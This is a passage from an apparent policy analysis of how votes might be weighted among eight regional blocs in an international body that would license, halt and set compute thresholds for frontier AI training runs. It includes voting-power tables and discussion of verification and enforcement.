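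The continental populations come from Worldometer's *Regions in the world by population (2026)* (2026), and those of the United States, China and India come from UN estimates. The research group Epoch AI used customs and production records to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022, and its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the computing power in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe at roughly 5 per cent. The table divides the other 13 per cent among five blocs by guesswork, with about half assigned to the Asia-Pacific.

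| Bloc | Population, millions | Share of compute | Share of population | Share by √population | Share by √compute | Votes under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 | 72% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 40.0% | 20 |
| China | 1,410 | 10% | 17.0% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14 |
| Asia-Pacific | 990 | 7% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13 |
| Europe | 745 | 5% | 9.0% | 10.8% | 10.6% | 11 |
| India | 1,480 | 1.5% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 5.8% | 11 |
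| Rest of Asia | 1,030 | 3% | 12.4% | 12.7% | 8.2% | 11 |
| Africa | 1,585 | 0.5% | 19.1% | 15.8% | 3.3% | 11 |
| Other Americas | 710 | 1% | 8.6% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 9 |

The Asia-Pacific bloc covers East and South-East Asia without China, plus Oceania. The bloc for the rest of Asia runs from Turkey to Bangladesh, and the European bloc includes Russia. A real treaty would be very unlikely to make Russia share a delegate with Ukraine, or Iran with Israel. China would also object to counting Taiwan in the Asia-Pacific bloc, although moving Taiwan's 23 million people into China's total would barely change the votes.

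The compute term mainly helps the United States, which would have 10 votes instead of 20 if the formula averaged only the other two terms. Under the full formula, the United States would have nearly eight times as many votes per person as India. It would have about twice as many if votes depended only on the square root of population.

### The limit of discounting

Taking the square root of each member's computing power would narrow a very large lead but not remove it. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on about 500 systems and found that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their computing power, China about 15 per cent and the rest of the world about 10 per cent. If these three shares belonged to three members, taking square roots would turn them into about 55, 25 and 20 per cent. The American lead over China would fall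 from 5 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, but the United States would still have more of this component of the vote than the other two together. To bring the American share below half, the founders would have to replace the square root with an exponent of about 0.38 or less.

The United States has only 40 per cent of the compute component in the eight-bloc table, mainly because six blocs share the compute outside the two leading countries, and the square roots of the parts of an amount add up to more than the square root of the whole. If those six were a single bloc, the American share would be 53 per cent. Founders could therefore change the American vote by redrawing the boundaries of other regions.

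### Power at three quotas

The next table gives each bloc's Penrose–Banzhaf index, with its share of the total power in brackets. A quota of 50 per cent means more than half, or 51 votes.

| | 51 votes | 62 votes | 75 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.547 (25.0%) | 0.438 (23.5%) | 0.211 (19.9%) |
| China | 0.234 (10.7%) | 0.203 (10.9%) | 0.133 (12.5%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.234 (10.7%) | 0.203 (10.9%) | 0.133 (12.5%) |
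| Each of the other five | 0.234 (10.7%) | 0.203 (10.9%) | 0.117 (11.0%) |
| Smallest groups that can pass a proposal | US and any three blocs, or any five without the US | US and any four, or any six without the US | US and any five, unless China and Asia-Pacific are both missing, or all seven without the US |
| Smallest groups that can block one | US and any three, or any five without the US | US and any two, or any four without the US | US and any one, China and Asia-Pacific, or any three without the US |
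| Combinations that pass, of 256 | 128 | 72 | 29 |

When a decision needs 51 or 62 votes, every bloc except the United States has the same power, although those blocs hold between 9 and 14 votes each. Africa has two more votes than the rest of the Americas and more than twice as many people, but no more power.

With exact weights and a quota of 75 per cent, China could block a proposal with any one of Europe, India, the rest of Asia or the Asia-Pacific. If the weights are rounded to whole votes, it could do so only with the Asia-Pacific.

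The United States, Europe, the Asia-Pacific and the other Americas contain a third of the world's people but together have 53 of the 100 votes, so they could pass anything that needed a simple majority. The other four blocs have the remaining 47 votes.

### Why compute is a poor basis for votes

Countries' shares of compute change much faster than their populations. In Pilz and colleagues' data, China's share rose from about 20 per cent in 2019 to 40 per cent in early 2022, then fell to 15 per cent by 2025. The peak may reflect gaps in the data. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

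Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. At that rate, the past year's chips account for about 60 per cent of all compute ever sold, so a count of compute would be badly out of date within a year.

Nobody knows exactly how much compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips, but claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds.

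Even with perfect records, China's share of the world's compute would depend on what officials counted. It is about 5 per cent by one count of computing power, 11.5 per cent by electrical capacity and 18 per cent by number of chips. Under the illustrative rule, a 5 per cent share would give China about 13 votes and an 18 per cent share about 16. If China had 16 votes, then China, the Asia-Pacific, Europe and India would together have exactly 50 and could block any proposal, which they cannot do with their present 49.

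A treaty would also have to specify whether to count chips by location or by owner. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider. Epoch AI lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and American companies would help run. The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If the campus were already drawing 5 gigawatts and officials counted by location, the rest of Asia would have about 15 votes instead of 11, more than China has.

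A company could therefore move votes between blocs by deciding where to build, much as shipowners can by choosing where to register their ships. The square root makes this cheapest where there is little compute. Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If someone installed 1.5 per cent of that in Africa, the African bloc would gain about one vote. The hardware would cost roughly $9 billion at the price per chip that Pilz and colleagues give for Colossus, xAI's supercomputer. The same hardware would add less than a tenth of a vote if it were installed in the United States.

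The most serious problem is that giving votes for compute rewards racing to build more of it. A bloc that bought fewer chips, which might be the treaty's aim, would lose votes to one that kept buying them. Freezing the count at some date would remove this incentive, but the votes would soon bear little relation to who had the compute. Governments would also have a reason to overstate their chip counts to gain votes, and to hide chips to escape limits on training.

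Total compute is a poor measure of the activity such a body would control. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Much of it runs existing models for customers, or goes to companies that train no frontier models.

The best argument for a compute term is that the United States would probably not join with only 10 votes. Founders could give it extra votes more openly by writing a fixed number into the treaty, with an expiry date. This would avoid counting chips and give nobody a reason to buy more of them to gain votes.

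### Authorising a very large training run

A body that licensed large training runs could mistakenly approve a dangerous run or refuse a safe one. The table shows how often the council as a whole would be wrong if each bloc judged a run correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and voted accordingly.

| Quota for approval | Dangerous run approved | Safe run refused |
|---|---|---|
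| 51 votes | 13% | 13% |
| 62 votes | 4% | 29% |
| 75 votes | 0.8% | 53% |

The risk of irreversible harm from approving a dangerous run favours a quota above a simple majority, even though refusing a safe run wastes time and money. But at 75 votes, the council would refuse more than half of all safe runs, giving developers a strong reason to train elsewhere. A quota of 62 is a reasonable compromise if a dangerous run would do several times as much harm as a delay.

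Real governments would not judge independently, because they would read the same safety reports, often written by the company that wanted the licence. They would therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and a higher quota would give less protection against these than the table suggests.

Governments would also base their votes on who was applying. With a threshold of 62 votes, the United States and any two other blocs could refuse every Chinese application, while China would need three partners to refuse every American one. A treaty could limit this bias by setting safety tests in advance and requiring blocs that opposed an application to name the test it had failed. Inspectors could then publish how often each bloc opposed applications that had passed.

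### Ordering an emergency halt

Once a run has started, it continues unless the council votes to halt it, so a high quota makes a dangerous run harder to stop. If a halt needed 62 votes, the same quota as for approval, the council in the example above would fail to stop a dangerous run 29 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for approving one by mistake.

The two rules would be consistent if a halt needed only 39 votes. Under a quota of 62, any group with 39 votes can refuse an application, so the same group could later stop the run if it changed its mind because of new evidence. The chance of missing a dangerous run would fall to 4 per cent, but the council would halt 29 per cent of safe runs if members voted on each one.

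A halt this easy to impose would be useful against a rival. With two partners, the United States could stop any Chinese training run. China, India, Africa and the rest of Asia together have 47 votes, enough to stop any American run. A 30-day halt on a system like Colossus, which cost about $7 billion, would waste about $150 million of that investment if its chips last four years. The lost time could matter more than the money if a competitor used it to catch up.

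A treaty could make abuse harder by limiting what 39 votes can do:

- a halt would lapse after 30 days unless 51 votes extended it;
- it would cover every run above a given size, including those in the countries that voted for it;
- members could not order a second halt on the same evidence.

A halt to all training runs would still hurt a country whose developers were halfway through a run much more than one whose developers had just finished. Inspectors could reduce this problem by checking the evidence before a vote, but there might not be time in an emergency.

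Any council of regional blocs would find it difficult to act quickly. At its full theoretical speed, Colossus could perform 10²⁵ operations in 14 hours and 10²⁶ in less than six days. Real runs are slower, but some could still finish before 54 African governments had agreed on instructions for their delegate. The United States, China and India each form a bloc alone and could decide within an hour. Together they have 45 of the 100 votes, and if the council counted only the votes cast in time, they could decide the response to an emergency by themselves. The quota should therefore be a share of all 100 votes, including those not cast.

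It would be faster to let the body's director order a halt for a few days while the blocs consult, provided members could not easily dismiss the director for doing so.

### Changing a compute threshold

Most proposed treaties regulate training runs above a certain amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed them and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. One chip like those in Colossus could reach the lowest threshold in 12 days at full speed, so that threshold would cover many universities and small companies. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

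Better algorithms gradually weaken a fixed threshold. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 10²⁴ within three years to keep covering such models. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal for yearly reviews and another for changes as often as every couple of months.

The blocs could hardly negotiate a new threshold every couple of months, so the treaty could lower it on a fixed schedule and use votes for exceptions. Lowering it faster than scheduled might need 51 votes, since a tighter limit is easy to undo, and raising it might need 62, since nobody can take back a model once it is released.

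These votes matter to states without frontier AI because a lower threshold could stop their developers from training models similar to those American and Chinese companies have already trained, which it would not affect. Under the illustrative rule, India, Africa, the rest of Asia and the other Americas together have 42 votes, enough to block any rise in the threshold, but the other four blocs could lower it without their support.

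### Allocating shared compute

Computing time is divisible, so allocating it is the only one of the four decisions that resembles dividing a prize. If 51 votes were enough to allocate it, the United States and any three partners could share all of it among themselves. The Shapley–Shubik index, which suits this kind of bargaining, gives the United States an expected share of 25 per cent and every other bloc 10.7 per cent. Africa would receive little more than half the share its population would justify.

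Raising the quota to 62 would still let the winners leave out three blocs. Instead of voting on the allocation each year, it would be better to set it by a formula in the treaty, for example one based on population and lack of existing compute, and require 62 votes to change the formula.

### What the United States and China could do outside

The United States would give up more than any other country by joining. Epoch AI's figures imply that a body without it would cover at most 28 per cent of the world's compute, and American companies could continue training at home. If it joined, its 20 votes would not give it a veto at any of the three quotas. With a quota of 62 votes, the other six blocs could pass a rule that the United States and China both opposed. Those two countries have about 82 per cent of the compute, and neither would be likely to obey such a rule.

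Raising the quota to 81 would let the United States block a proposal alone, but any two other blocs could also block one together. If founders decide that the body cannot work without an American veto, naming the veto in the treaty and limiting it to a few subjects would be less damaging than raising the quota, though China would presumably demand a veto too.

China has more to gain from joining, because a treaty could limit a rival with about seven times its compute. It is also in a weaker position if it stays out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. But China could train models outside the body with chips it already has, smuggled chips and data centres abroad. The United States would then have a good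 reason to refuse limits on itself.

### What other states could withhold

The states that supply chips have far more leverage than their votes give them. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026) also identifies SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands as chokepoints. Europe and the Asia-Pacific have 24 votes between them, too few to block a proposal at any of the three quotas.

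Cutting off supply would take effect quickly. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that received no new chips for a year would then have 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had. But existing data centres would keep running, so a boycott would do more to prevent the next generation of training runs than to stop the current one.

Suppliers would find it hard to carry out such a threat. Taiwan accounts for about 12 per cent of the world's AI-related exports and South Korea for 6 per cent, according to The Asset's *AI rewires trade* (2026), and American companies are their most important customers. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for their defence. Taiwan's position is especially awkward because it is not a UN member, and China would resist any treaty that gave Taiwan a separate role.

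Most countries have neither frontier AI nor a place in the chip supply chain. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) calls their people the "Global AI Majority" and distinguishes between a say in the rules and access to the technology. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. More than 150 countries have no major centre for AI computing.

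These states have a strong claim to a vote, because an AI accident or a new weapon could harm their people as much as anyone else's. They could not stop an American or Chinese training run by withholding resources, but they could make a treaty hard to enforce. A developer that lost its licence could rent a data centre in a country that had not joined. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of large planned projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, so there will be more such places, though some of the projects may not go ahead.

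Voting weight alone may not win these states over. India, Africa, the rest of Asia and the other Americas together hold 42 votes, enough to block any licence that needs 62, and they could use that power to bargain for shared compute. This would work only if all four blocs acted together. The Gulf states and Bangladesh are in the same bloc but have different interests, because the Gulf states plan to host large data centres for American companies.

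Adan and colleagues recommend stronger regional bodies, which would help blocs prepare common positions. They also recommend safety assurances that would let frontier states share access with less worry about misuse. Offering access could attract poorer states more than offering another vote or two, since the power table shows that one or two extra votes often don't change a state's voting power.

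### Companies, secrecy and enforcement

Companies own most of the assets that the body would regulate. Pilz and colleagues found that the private sector's share of AI supercomputing rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If votes were based on compute, the United States would gain votes mainly because of what these five companies had bought. The companies' advisers would also know more about compute than most delegates would.

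Small states would be in an even weaker position. Camelli and de Mooij warn that these states may end up negotiating with companies as well as governments. A company could offer a government a data centre shortly before a vote, and nobody could easily tell whether the offer was an investment or a bribe. The treaty could require delegates to disclose meetings with developers and bar them from holding shares in AI companies. It could also fund technical staff for each bloc, so that delegates did not have to rely on a company's experts.

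Delegates would need to know something about a training run before voting on it, but developers and governments would want to keep the details secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even the location or capacity of a data centre could reveal strategic information. It describes confidential computing, in which a developer and an inspector run agreed test code on a model and both see only the final result. This method is not secure against every government. The advisory board also suggests neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together.

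If delegates saw only test results, the inspectors who chose the tests would gain much of the real power. A bloc that could not examine the evidence would have to trust the inspectors or vote with its allies. Staff from several rival countries could run each test together, so no single government controlled the result.

Enforcement could begin with the companies that rent out computing power. Under a system the advisory board considers promising, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run. The computing provider would check the notice before granting access, and only licensed developers could rent large amounts of computing power. But Google, Meta and some other leading developers own the data centres they use, so they would be checking themselves.

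Inspectors or special hardware would have to cover those cases. Expert opinion on the hardware ranges from thinking it could be developed for mass production in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to thinking it impossible. Until such hardware exists, the council would depend on governments to carry out its decisions. For example, a vote to halt a training run in Texas would take effect only if American officials enforced it.

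### Where governments stand in late 2026

No international body can license or halt a frontier training run. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two institutions, an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Camelli and de Mooij explain that the panel assesses evidence, while the dialogue lets governments, companies and researchers exchange views for two days a year. The dialogue does not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The UN scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for July 2026 in Geneva and May 2027.

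Camelli and de Mooij want the dialogue to produce a "roadmap" that includes a common framework for testing frontier models and a plan for shared access to compute. Governments could agree to both without deciding how to weight votes. The Shanghai-based WAICO has no authority over anyone's chips.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause a developer's work. Britain, the United States, Japan and several other governments have set up such institutes, so the network could start with existing staff. The treaty would still have to specify how the institutes reach a decision when they disagree, and whether a small country's institute could stop a company in a large one.
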